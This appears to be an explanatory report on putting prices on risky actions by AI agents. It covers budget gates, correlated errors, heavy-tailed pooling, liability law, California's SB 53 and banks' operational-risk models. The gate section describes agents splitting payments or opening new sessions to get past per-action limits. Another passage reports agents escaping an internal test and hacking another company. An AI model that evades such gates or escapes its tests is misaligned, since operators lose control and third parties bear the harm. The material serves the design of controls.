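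A firm with $10 million is still in danger, because one loss would take everything it has. If it carries on indefinitely and keeps all its gains, its chance of ever being ruined is about 62%, by a standard formula from insurance mathematics. For a firm that starts with $100 million, the same formula gives less than 0.1%. The expected-loss rule gives both firms the same answer because capital isn't one of its inputs.

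One reply is to add a ruin constraint, which limits the chance of bankruptcy over a period. If the small firm accepts a 1% chance per year, it can take about 1,000 of these actions a year and earn about $150,000. It could also insure the loss. A premium of $120 per action would leave it $30 ahead with no risk of ruin, provided the insurer can pay.

Another reply is to raise the price of each action. The reference formula in Chen's *Foundations* does this. If the safe substitute is harmless, the price of an action with loss L is

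(1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)],

where E is an average over outcomes and a higher γ means more aversion to risk. With γ set to 1/$2,000,000, to match the firm's capital, the action costs about $2,900 instead of $100, and is plainly not worth $150. The price depends heavily on γ, though. It is about $320 at 1/$5,000,000 and about $199,000 at 1/$1,000,000, so somebody has to defend the choice.

### Budgets and splitting

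The more general reply is a budget over all actions in place of a separate test for each. Chen's gate, which deducts a cautious estimate of each action's price from a budget, comes with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true prices of all the actions taken add up to no more than the starting budget. (Chen's Actuarial Action Interface puts the gate into software.)

The guarantee requires all the cautious estimates to hold at once with that same probability, so selection is a problem here too. Chen warns that conformal prediction, a common way to set error margins from past cases, generally has to be used in a special variant when the agent uses the estimates to choose its actions.

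The guarantee also limits the sum of the prices, not the money actually lost. If the price is the expected loss, a $1 million budget pays for 10,000 of the $100 actions above, which together have a nearly 10% chance of losing $10 million or more. A budget in expected dollars therefore also needs a limit on the worst case.

A budget does help with splitting. If a gate blocks any refund above $500, an agent can still pay out $5,000 in ten refunds. It may do this without bad intent, by trying smaller payments after a large one fails. Splitting also reduces the total toll when a gate prices each refund as if it were the only one. If the toll for a total exposure of E dollars is E²/100,000, a single $5,000 refund costs $250, but ten $500 refunds priced separately cost $2.50 each, or $25 in all.

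Chen removes this discount by setting the charge for each action to the amount it adds to the toll on the running total. The first $500 refund then costs $2.50, the tenth costs $47.50, and all ten cost $250. In general, if Φ(E) is the toll on a total exposure of E, the charge for each action is Φ(after) − Φ(before). When the charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the starting and final exposure.

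This works only inside what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, such as one company's refunds over a rolling week. The gate must count all the exposure inside the boundary and update the total before the next action. An agent can still escape the higher toll by opening a new session, using another legal entity, relabelling the refund as a credit or passing the work to a second agent. Chen proposes widening the boundary, with rules that add up everything under common control. The sum also fails when the order of the actions matters, as when an agent deletes the backups and then the live table.

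### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to misjudge the same situation in the same way, so an operator who runs many copies can't rely on their errors being independent and averaging out.

Averaging estimates from several copies reduces error less when the copies share errors. If each estimate has a standard deviation of $50 and any two have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten has a standard deviation of $40, compared with about $16 if the errors were independent. Adding more copies never brings it below about $39. Shared errors do make the optimizer's curse milder, as titotal notes, because an error that affects all the options equally leaves their order unchanged. This doesn't help a gate, which would admit a whole class of bad actions if every estimate were $50 too low.

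Xu and colleagues model how a shared fault, such as a bad model update, affects losses. The fault occurs with probability q. If it occurs, every agent has a loss Yₛᵧₛ drawn from a worse distribution; otherwise, each agent has a separate loss Yᵢᵈ. They then consider the average loss over N agents as N grows.

1. If there is no shared fault, the separate losses average out, and the average settles at E[Yᵢᵈ].

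2. If there is a shared fault, the average settles at the higher figure E[Yₛᵧₛ].

3. For a very large fleet, the average loss therefore has only two possible values, with probabilities 1 − q and q. The variance of such a quantity is q(1 − q) times the square of the gap between them:

Var → q(1 − q)(E[Yₛᵧₛ] − E[Yᵢᵈ])².

A larger fleet doesn't reduce the risk from shared errors, because that part of the formula doesn't depend on N. Suppose each of 10,000 agents loses an average of $100 in an ordinary month, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and a shared fault with a 1% chance each month raises the average to $5,100. If the agents' errors were all independent, the fleet's average loss per agent would have a standard deviation of $10. The shared fault raises that to about $500. A monthly benefit of $200 per agent would still pass the rule, because it exceeds the expected loss of $150. But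 in a month with the shared fault, the fleet loses $51 million on average, compared with $1 million in an ordinary month.

Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer would need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop for this kind of loss. Their formula models shared faults but does not measure how often those faults happen.

### When pooling makes things worse

Pooling can fail even when the losses are independent. Suppose n firms share the losses from their agents equally. A firm then pays more than a very large sum x only if the total exceeds nx, and with heavy tails that usually takes a single loss of that size. For Pareto losses with a minimum of θ, each firm has a chance of (θ/(nx))^α of suffering such a loss. With n firms, the chance that a given firm pays more than x is therefore about n^(1 − α) times what it would be without the pool.

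| α | Effect of a 100-firm pool on one firm's chance of paying a very large sum |
|---|---|
| 2 | falls to a hundredth |
| 1.5 | falls to a tenth |
| 1.1 | falls by 37% |
| 0.9 | rises by 58% |
| 0.5 | rises tenfold |

When α is below 1, the mean is infinite and pooling makes a very large payment more likely. Each firm pays a smaller share of any one disaster but contributes to a hundred times as many, and the higher frequency outweighs the smaller share. Pooling also makes the firms more likely to fail together.

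Yuyu Chen (not the Chen who designed the runtime), Embrechts and Wang proved a stronger result in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022). For identically distributed Pareto losses with α at or below 1, pooling raises the chance of paying more than x for every x above the smallest possible loss, not only for very large x. With two firms, an α of 1 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the chance of paying more than $5,000 rises from 20% to about 24%. Value at risk is therefore higher with the pool at every probability level.

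The losses must be independent or negatively related in a weak sense, so that a small loss at one firm doesn't make small losses at the others more likely. The theorem also covers rare disasters, in which each firm usually loses nothing but occasionally suffers a Pareto loss. Later work relaxes the conditions. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading such losses more evenly steadily increases the risk, and extends versions of the result to some positively dependent losses. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to losses that are not identically distributed.

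Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove that pooling identically distributed losses can be worse at every level only if their mean is infinite, whatever their dependence. They also point out that their result doesn't imply that a firm that is risk-averse in the usual economic sense should stay out of the pool, because its expected utility is minus infinity whether or not it joins.

Diversification can fail even when losses have an upper limit, as real losses do. Ibragimov and Walden showed in 2007 that, for a class of symmetric infinite-mean losses, pooling still makes the total more spread out after the extremes are cut off at a sufficiently distant limit. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden studied "diversification disasters" under infinite-mean models in papers from 2009 and 2011. Chen, Embrechts and Wang cite both lines of work.

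The number of losses that must be pooled to get a stable average depends heavily on the cap on each loss. With an α of 0.9 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the standard deviation of the average falls to a tenth of the mean at about 500 losses if the cap is $100,000, and at about 64,000 if it is $50 million.

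## What a loss figure in dollars leaves out

A company's capital caps what it can lose, but not the damage it can do. Its victims bear whatever it can't pay for, and a loss figure that stops at the company's own assets counts none of it. (Examples without a named source are invented.)

### Whose loss the number counts

Suppose an operator has $1 million of assets, and its agent proposes an action with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected loss to society is 0.00001 × $1 billion, or $10,000. The operator can lose at most $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10. If the action is worth $200 to the operator, a gate that counts only the operator's loss will allow it, even though the action leaves society $9,800 worse off on average.

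A court can't collect money that a defendant doesn't have, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Such people take on too many risky activities and may take too little care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

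The operator's figure leaves out more of the expected damage when the tail is heavier. Suppose losses follow the Pareto distribution used earlier, with a minimum of $1,000, and the largest possible loss is $1 billion. An operator with $1 million would pay about 91% of the expected damage if α is 1.3, 71% if it is 1.1, and 36% if it is 0.9.

In principle, the remedy is to set each L in the rule to the total damage, whoever bears it. But an operator that does this gives up actions that would be profitable for it, so it needs a reason to do so.

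### What liability and insurance can correct

Under strict liability, an operator owes damages for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it owes them only if it took less than due care. Suppose a $6 check would halve the chance of the $1 billion accident. The check prevents $5,000 of expected damage, but under strict liability it saves the operator only $5, so the operator skips it. Under negligence, if courts regard the check as due care, an operator that runs it owes no damages and saves the full $10, so it has reason to pay for the check.

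That is why Shavell finds that negligence gives poorer injurers a stronger incentive to take care. But if the check cost $11, the operator would skip it under either rule. And even after paying for the check, the operator will take the $200 action, whose expected damage is now $5,000, because it owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the reverse, that strict liability leads to more care, when care costs money and not just effort. A court can't later collect money already spent on care, so care is effectively cheaper for an operator that might go bankrupt. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect matters less when harm is unlikely, and for the $6 check it is worth less than a cent.

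Insurance could make the operator pay for more of the damage, but an operator with few assets has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise have borne. A government can make cover compulsory. In Shavell's later paper, a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of $1,000. The premium for compulsory cover of $500,000 would be $5,000. Full cover for the $1 billion accident would cost $10,000 per action at a fair price, so the operator would drop the $200 action.

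Compulsory cover may also make people more careful, depending on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can observe the $6 check can charge $5,000 less when the operator runs it. If the insurer can't observe it, an operator with full cover has no financial reason to run it. Compulsory cover can also prevent worthwhile activity, because a firm may be unable to pay a $10,000 premium for an action that will earn it $15,000 later. And a fair premium depends on an estimate of the mean loss, which insurers also struggle to make when losses are heavy-tailed. If they respond with limits and exclusions, victims again bear the largest losses.

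The other remedies have gaps too. A minimum-asset rule keeps out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell's example is a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 that would need $2 million in assets to operate. Extending liability to a parent company helps if the parent has money and can control the risk. Safety regulation doesn't depend on the operator's wealth, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and an operator that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. Shavell suggests a combination of remedies would work best.

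### Which harms have a price

An agent that counts everyone's losses must still decide what each loss is worth. Suppose an agent at a clinic proposes a new appointment schedule that would save $1,000 but waste $400 of scanner time. The schedule would also delay one patient's scan, raising that patient's chance of dying by 1 in 50,000, and create a 1% chance of revealing another patient's diagnosis to an employer.

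The clinic can look up the market price of scanner time. For the risk of death, which has no market price, regulators use a conventional figure called the value of a statistical life. It measures how much people will pay for small reductions in that risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. At that rate, the added risk of death from the delayed scan comes to $264.

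Regulators use the figure of $13.2 million per death prevented to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A road-safety rule that costs $500 million passes if it prevents 50 deaths, a benefit of $660 million, but fails if it prevents only 30, a benefit of $396 million.

Economists estimate the dollar value of a statistical life mainly from surveys and from the extra pay that dangerous jobs command. The pay data are misleading if workers don't know the risks or have no better job to go to, and survey respondents find tiny probabilities hard to picture. Richer people will also pay more for safety, so using a separate value for each person would make richer people's deaths count for more. US agencies generally avoid this by using one average figure for everybody. In 2003, after older Americans protested, the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped an analysis that valued the lives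 of people over 70 at 37% less.

The $13.2 million figure applies only to small risks. Hardly anyone would accept that amount in exchange for certain death, so an agent can't use it to price an action that will probably kill someone. The figure also gives the same expected loss, $13,200, for a one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one. Anyone who thinks a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths has to add to the estimate for the disaster.

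Consent is a more serious problem when the agent works for a private company. The public pays for road-safety rules and also benefits from them. But the clinic keeps the $1,000 while the patient bears the risk, and adding $264 to the clinic's calculation doesn't pay the patient anything. The usual reply is that scheduling would be impossible if every tiny risk needed consent, and that patients gain overall from an efficient clinic. That is persuasive when a patient bears the risk of a delayed scan, but much less so when the risk falls on a stranger who never uses the clinic.

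Any dollar figure for the revealed diagnosis is open to dispute. The clinic could use the likely fine, but that measures the clinic's loss, not the patient's. It could ask what the patient would pay to keep the diagnosis secret, or what the patient would accept to have it revealed. A patient with few savings might pay $500 to keep it secret but refuse any sum to have it revealed. Someone who thinks patients have a right to confidentiality will object to both questions, because both treat the breach as something the clinic may buy. Lost trust is also hard to price, because the clinic can count the patients who leave but not those who stay and no longer tell their doctors the truth.

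The scanner time and the delayed scan together cost $664, which leaves $336 of the benefit. The chance of revealing a diagnosis is 1%, so the schedule passes only if that loss is valued at less than $33,600, and a gate that omits the loss counts it as $0.

### Laws that keep deaths and dollars apart

Lawmakers sometimes set limits on both kinds of harm without fixing a rate of exchange between them. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful AI models. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

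- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The law doesn't combine deaths and serious injuries with property damage into one total. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage crosses neither threshold, although valuing each death at $13.2 million would bring the total to about $1.43 billion. The first threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death, so dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, not the value of a life. The law also excludes some financial losses. A fall in a company's share value, however large, doesn't count as property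 damage.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. A developer that loses control of a model must file a report if one person is injured, but if the only result is property damage, it must report only if the incident qualifies on other grounds, such as damage above $1 billion from a catastrophic risk.

Thresholds like these also leave out some incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. A California emergency-services official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The official's office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

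SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to KPMG. New York and Illinois have passed laws with a virtually identical definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 as current law and reported that the governor had asked state agencies for recommendations on expanding incident reporting. In September, US senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

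### Whose attitude to risk

Even when everyone agrees on the prices, the expected-loss rule is risk-neutral. It counts a certain loss of $100 the same as a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, and how risk-averse they are varies a good deal.

Suppose an agent manages a user's savings and can either take a guaranteed $400 or accept an even chance of gaining $2,000 or losing $1,000. The gamble is worth $500 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. The exponential formula in Chen's *Foundations* can represent a more cautious user. With γ at 1/$20,000, the gamble is worth about $444 and the agent still takes it. With γ at 1/$5,000, it is worth about $278, so the agent should take the $400.

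One way to choose γ is to treat the agent as the user's proxy and copy the user's attitude to risk. Another is to treat it as a tool and let the developer set γ or restrict it to a sensible range. A proxy respects users' choices about their own money, but it will be reckless if the user is. A tool is easier to keep within bounds, but it may take risks that a cautious user would have refused, and that user may reasonably feel wronged even if the gamble pays off.

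A proxy also needs good evidence about its user's attitude to risk. People's real choices are a better guide to this than what they say they would do in a hypothetical case, and their general descriptions of themselves and their track records are more reliable than their rankings of lotteries. Developers commonly fit a model to people's preferences by having them rate options, which for risk means rating lotteries, so this method collects the less reliable evidence. The better evidence is coarse, so assigning each user to one of a few preset classes, such as cautious or moderate, may work better than learning an exact γ.

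Neither approach settles what to do when someone else bears the loss. A user who enjoys risk can reasonably gamble with their own savings, but that doesn't entitle them to gamble with a neighbour's. The operator in the first example could be quite cautious about its own $1 million and still accept the risk of the $1 billion accident, because it loses the same $1 million whether the damage is $1 million or $1 billion.

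### Why put a price on it anyway

People who refuse to put a price on a harm still have to trade it off against money. A hospital might buy a safeguard that costs $2 million for each death it prevents and turn down another that costs $5 million. Its managers would then be acting as if preventing a death is worth between $2 million and $5 million, whatever they believe about the value of life.

Unstated prices also tend to be inconsistent. If one department spends $50 million per death prevented while another refuses to spend $1 million to prevent one, moving $50 million from the first to the second would prevent about 49 more deaths, assuming the second could keep preventing deaths at that cost. Nobody would notice the inconsistency from risk registers that label both hazards "severe".

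People other than auditors can also challenge an explicit price. A patients' group can't do much with a gate that rates a privacy breach as "medium", but if the clinic has written down $5,000, the group can argue for $50,000. The new schedule passes at $5,000 and fails at $50,000, so the argument could determine whether it is approved. This only works if the people who bear the harm can see the price and have some power to change it, and they have neither when the figure is buried in a vendor's settings.

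The clinic can also use both methods, pricing scanner time and small delays in dollars and setting a separate limit on how many patients' records the agent may touch in a day. A lower limit protects more patients but sends more work to the staff. The clinic can choose the limit without first deciding what a diagnosis is worth.

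## Simulation studies of banks' operational-risk models

Banks tried to quantify rare, very large losses long before there were AI agents to govern. Under Basel II, an international set of bank-capital rules, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) let a bank use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk. The capital had to cover the bank's operational losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Regulators later withdrew the AMA.

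Researchers tested banks' operational-risk models on artificial losses drawn from a distribution they chose. They therefore knew the true risk and could measure how far an estimate was from it, which a bank can't do.

### The loss distribution approach

Most AMA banks used a method called the loss distribution approach. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, set out its equations. In outline it works like this:

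1. Sort past losses into cells. Basel II has eight business lines and seven types of event, which makes 56 cells. External fraud in retail banking is one of them.
2. For each cell, fit a frequency distribution to the number of losses per year. Banks usually choose the Poisson distribution, which needs only the average number.
3. Fit a severity distribution to the size of the losses. Some banks fit a curve only to losses above a high threshold and use the recorded losses as they stand below it.
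4. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses from the frequency distribution, drawing a size for each one, and adding them up. Repeat this, say, a million times.
5. Find the annual total that only 0.1% of the simulated years exceed. This is the cell's 99.9% value at risk.
6. Combine the cells, either by adding up their values at risk or by simulating them together with assumed correlations.

The method normally treats losses as independent of each other, and their sizes as independent of their number. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015) doubt both assumptions in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*. For example, a single practice, poor mortgage underwriting before the 2008 crisis, led to many legal claims.

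An operator could estimate its agents' expected loss by following the same steps but taking the average simulated annual loss instead of the 99.9% point. That average is the number of losses per year times the mean loss, so errors in the severity distribution affect it as well as the 99.9% point, though not equally.

### One loss sets the figure

Since a huge total usually comes from a single loss when tails are heavy, a cell with λ losses a year has a chance of about λ × P(X > x) of losing more than a very large sum x. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives the single-loss approximation, which Klaus Böcker and Claudia Klüppelberg published in 2005. For Pareto losses with a minimum of θ, the 99.9% annual loss is roughly

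θ × (1,000λ)^(1/α).

For a hypothetical cell with 25 losses a year and a minimum loss of $10,000, the formula gives the amount that only one loss in 25,000 exceeds.

| α | 99.9% annual loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about $100 million | $2.75 million |
| 1.0 | $250 million | infinite |
| 0.9 | about $770 million | infinite |

The approximation leaves out the year's other losses. At an α of 1.1, the other 24 total about $2.6 million on average, so leaving them out hardly matters. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) shows that the approximation becomes more accurate as tails get heavier and is very inaccurate when the tail is fairly light.

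A bank would need 1,000 years to record 25,000 losses in this cell. In ten years it records 250, and at an α of 1.1 the largest is typically about $2 million, so the model has to extend the curve from there to $100 million. Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether internal or external data could support a 99.9% estimate. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules. Mignola, who also chaired the loss-data consortium ORX, told a London conference that the 99.9% standard was fundamentally flawed, according to Central Banking's *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*.

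The mean depends on the same extrapolation, since about 59% of it comes from losses above $2 million.

### Too few losses

Even if losses follow a Pareto distribution exactly, estimating the tail exponent α from 250 losses gives a standard error of about 0.07 when α is 1.1. Within two standard errors of 1.1, the 99.9th-percentile annual loss ranges from $35 million to $380 million.

*Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes* (Larsen, 2015) measured this kind of error by simulation. Larsen, who worked at Deutsche Bank, fitted a Pareto distribution to anonymized ORX losses above €100,000, which gave an α of 1.11. Larsen treated that distribution as the truth, which put the true 99.9% annual loss at €213 million. Larsen then drew a sample from it, fitted a new α to the sample and recalculated the 99.9% annual loss, repeating the procedure 40,000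 times for each sample size.

The table shows the range that contains the middle 90% of the errors. The annual loss figures are Larsen's, and the figures for the mean follow from the same Pareto distribution.

| Losses in the sample | Error in the 99.9% annual loss | Error in the mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −70% to +269% | −59% to infinite |
| 500 | −43% to +77% | −40% to about +210% |
| 1,000 | −33% to +49% | −32% to about +92% |
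| 2,500 | −22% to +29% | −23% to about +43% |

Large overestimates are a bigger problem for the mean here than for the 99.9% loss. With 100 losses, about one sample in seven gives an estimated α of 1 or below, which makes the estimated mean infinite, while the estimated 99.9% loss stays finite.

Larsen needed around 500 losses above €100,000 to have a 90% chance that the estimate was no more than about 30% too high if the severity was lognormal, and 1,500 if it was Pareto. Larsen's figures imply about five such losses a year, so the Pareto model would need about 300 years of records.

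Banks usually fit a distribution to the sizes of their losses by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded losses most probable. Opdyke and Cavallo (2012), in *Estimating operational risk capital*, found that the resulting capital estimates are also too high on average, sometimes dramatically, even when the losses are independent and come from one distribution. The overstatement is larger when the tail is heavier.

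This happens because capital rises more when α is estimated too low than it falls when α is estimated too high. Suppose α in the invented cell is really 1.1, but the estimate is equally likely to be 1.05 or 1.15. The estimated 99.9% loss is then either $154 million or $67 million, and the average of the two is about 11% too high. The estimated mean loss is either $210,000 or about $77,000, and the average is 30% too high.

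Larsen's results support the claim, with a qualification. With 100 Pareto losses, the average estimate of the 99.9% loss was 36% too high, but the median estimate was 2% too low. Slightly more than half of banks relying on such estimates would hold too little capital, while a few would hold several times too much. Opdyke (2014) proposes a corrected estimator that lowers the capital figure and makes it more stable from quarter to quarter. It is designed to correct capital, so an operator who needs a mean would have to correct that separately.

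### Missing small losses and unwelcome large ones

Banks often record only losses above some minimum, so the modeller has to estimate the losses missing below it. A lognormal distribution has a location parameter, μ, and a spread parameter, σ. A low μ with a high σ implies that the bank left many small losses unrecorded. A higher μ with a lower σ implies fewer missing losses, but may fit the recorded ones almost as well.

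Opdyke and Cavallo found that cutting off the small losses in this way increases the upward bias. It also strengthens the correlation between the parameters, which makes the estimates more sensitive to departures from the model's assumptions. Zhou, Durfee and Fabozzi (2016) describe the same problems with truncated data.

Ames and colleagues plotted how well each combination of μ and σ explained the losses in one cell at a real US bank, whose identity they disguised. The plot had a long ridge of combinations that fit the data about equally well, whereas a well-behaved model would have had a single peak. Along the ridge, the required capital could be $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. The mean of a lognormal, exp(μ + σ²/2), also depends on which of these combinations the modeller chooses.

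A single large loss can also change the estimate substantially. In an example from *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), five outliers invalidated the conclusions from maximum likelihood. Robust estimators limit how much any one loss can affect the estimate. Opdyke and Cavallo compared two of them with maximum likelihood and found one, the optimally bias-robust estimator, very promising for estimating capital.

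Ames and colleagues object that the outliers may be the most informative losses in the record, which seems right for heavy tails. If a clerk typed three extra zeros, the modeller should want a method that gives the entry little weight. But giving little weight to the loss from a bank's first rogue trader discards almost everything the bank has learned about the tail. A robust method can't distinguish these cases from the loss amounts alone, and an operator would have the same difficulty the first time one of its agents wiped a database.

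### The choice of curve

Larsen also fitted several distributions to the same ORX losses. The choice of distribution is a different source of error, because it remains even if the parameters of every distribution are known exactly.

| Distribution | Mean loss above €100,000 | 99.9% annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | €0.45 million | €14 million |
| Lognormal | €0.5 million | €51 million |
| Generalized beta | €0.7 million | €156 million |
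| Pareto | €1 million | €217 million |
| Log-logistic | €66 million | €415 million |

(The annual losses are from Larsen's full simulations. The means follow from the fitted parameters. Larsen's own table gives lower means for the first three distributions, including an impossible €100,000 for losses that all exceed that amount.)

Across the first four curves, the mean varies by a factor of about two and the 99.9% loss by a factor of 15. An operator who could rule out the log-logistic would therefore be much better off using the mean. But the log-logistic has an infinite mean when its shape parameter is 1 or less, and the fitted value was only about 0.001 above 1. A tiny change in the data would have moved the mean from €66 million to infinity while barely changing the 99.9% loss.

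Checking the fit rules out some curves. Larsen found that the Weibull was too light for the largest losses in this data set, the lognormal fitted well throughout, and the log-logistic fitted the smaller losses poorly. But no loss in the record exceeded €30 million, so these checks can't test the part of the curve that produces a figure of €51 million or €217 million.

A more flexible curve doesn't solve this either. The generalized beta distribution, which has four parameters, looked best across Larsen's four data sets, but its estimates were also the least stable. When it was fitted to 100 losses, its estimate of the 99.9% loss averaged more than six times the true value.

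### Losses borrowed from other banks

Basel II required banks to use data on other firms' losses in their models, and few banks had enough large losses of their own. When Ames and colleagues wrote, ORX had pooled about 350,000 losses of more than €20,000 from 65 member firms. Pooling on this scale reduces the small-sample error but also brings in losses that may be irrelevant to the bank using them.

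If the invented bank has fitted an α of 1.1 to 250 losses and another bank's $100 million fine then enters the data, the estimate of α falls to about 1.06. Although the invented bank itself has not changed, its 99.9% loss rises from $100 million to about $139 million, and its mean loss rises by 57%, from $110,000 to $173,000.

Ames and colleagues report that banks saw other banks' losses as infecting their own capital estimates. Penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could drive the capital of a bank that played no part in setting it. The loss-data consortium ORX removes the circumstances of each loss to protect its members, leaving little more than the region, business line and event type. A bank therefore has trouble showing a regulator that a particular loss is irrelevant to it.

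A bank's size also matters, since a fine that a global bank can absorb may be larger than a small bank's entire business. In *Scaling operational loss data and its systemic risk implications*, Torresetti and Nordio warn that using outside losses without scaling them could distort capital charges, and could put the whole banking system at risk if many banks rely on the same pool of data. Scaling helps account for differences in size, but it doesn't establish that a loss could have happened at the bank in question.

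The cell a loss is assigned to can matter as much as the choice of data. For example, LIBOR rigging could count as internal fraud or as a bad business practice. Ames and colleagues note that the same large loss may have no visible effect on capital in one cell and "blow up" the model in another.

### Adding up the cells

When losses have an infinite mean, adding the cells' values at risk can understate the bank's total risk, even though the sum makes no allowance for the chance that bad years in different cells won't coincide. This happens for the same reason that pooling can increase risk.

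Suppose a bank has two independent cells like the invented one. Together they have 50 losses a year, so the single-loss approximation gives their joint 99.9% loss directly. At an α of 1.1, the joint figure is about $187 million, less than the $199 million from adding the two cells' separate figures. At an α of 0.9, it is about $1.66 billion, more than the $1.54 billion sum.

In *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova (2006) used worked examples and simulations to examine diversification and extremely heavy tails in AMA models, focusing mainly on infinite means. Their warning still has support from Chen and Wang, who urge great caution with classic methods whenever a modeller can't exclude an infinite mean.

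A bank's expected loss is always the sum of the expected losses in its cells, so the mean doesn't have the problem with diversification, but it has a worse one. If even one of the 56 cells has an α of 1 or below, the expected loss for the whole bank is infinite, however well the bank has measured the other 55.

### Steadier numbers

Ames and colleagues suggest that regulators could use data from many banks to fix the shape of the tail for each type of event, leaving each bank to estimate only the scale. This would make the estimates more stable. But if regulators set α at 1.1 for the invented cell when the true value is 1.0, the bank will consistently report $100 million when it needs $250 million.

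Ames and colleagues, like Larsen, also raise the possibility of estimating a less extreme point, such as the 95% loss, and multiplying it up. But the right multiplier depends on α. To get from the loss that one in 500 losses exceeds to the loss that one in 25,000 exceeds, the multiplier is 50^(1/α), which is 35 at an α of 1.1 and 77 at 0.9. A fixed multiplier gives a more stable answer mainly because it assumes α is already known. Ames and colleagues say the idea needs testing.

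Peters and colleagues tested a simpler formula that the Basel Committee had proposed in 2016 to replace banks' own models. The formula combined a measure of the bank's business volume with its average annual losses over ten years, giving extra weight to losses above €10 million and €100 million. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years for banks whose business and underlying risk never changed. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, and about ten of these came from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution.

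Capital under the formula could still more than double from one year to the next, and it could differ by more than a factor of two between banks with identical risks. Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the AMA, so they had a reason to look for cases where its replacement did badly. But one would expect this result from any formula that relies on a ten-year average of heavy-tailed losses.

### People and simulated losses

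In all of these simulations, losses continue to follow the distribution that the researcher chose. Nobody tightens a control after a bad year or delays recording a loss until the next quarter. The simulations also include no incentive to fit the model in a way that produces a particular result.

A bank's modeller may have a reason to prefer a lower estimate, since a higher one ties up more of the bank's capital. Someone has to choose among curves that put the same cell's 99.9% loss at €51 million or €217 million, and someone has to decide whether to classify a fine under fraud or business practices. Simulation can measure how much these choices could change the estimate, but only records from real banks can show how people made them.

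## How banks' operational-risk models fared in use

Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in June 2004, gave banks three ways to set capital against operational risk. The first two were simple formulas. Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank held 15% of its average gross income over three years, excluding any year with negative income. Under the Standardised Approach, it divided its gross income among eight business lines and held 12% to 18% of the income from each. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank could use its own model if it demonstrated that the model was accurate.

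Peters and colleagues explain that an AMA bank could subtract from its capital requirement any expected losses it had already provided for. Basel II therefore treated the mean loss as a running cost and used capital to cover losses above it in bad years. An agent that follows the expected-loss rule accounts only for the mean loss.

US regulators made the AMA compulsory for the largest banks, while most other countries let banks choose whether to apply for it. Large banks had a financial reason to apply, because a low risk estimate from the model could bring their capital requirement below what the simple formulas gave.

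### The withdrawal

The Basel Committee proposed removing the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 4, 2016). It argued that the AMA was inherently complex and that banks modelled their losses in so many different ways that nobody could compare the results. The Committee believed that this had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios generally. It adopted a single formula for all banks in December 2017.

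CRR III is the European Union law that implements what the Committee decided in 2017. *The AMA method* (Buczak, 2026) wrongly describes the Committee as implementing CRR III, and dates the withdrawal to 2024. Most of the new framework has applied in the EU since 2025, and the Bank of England issued its final rules in January 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. More detailed EU rules published in September define which income, expenses and losses count, according to MLex's *EU banks face detailed new rules for measuring operational risk* (2026).

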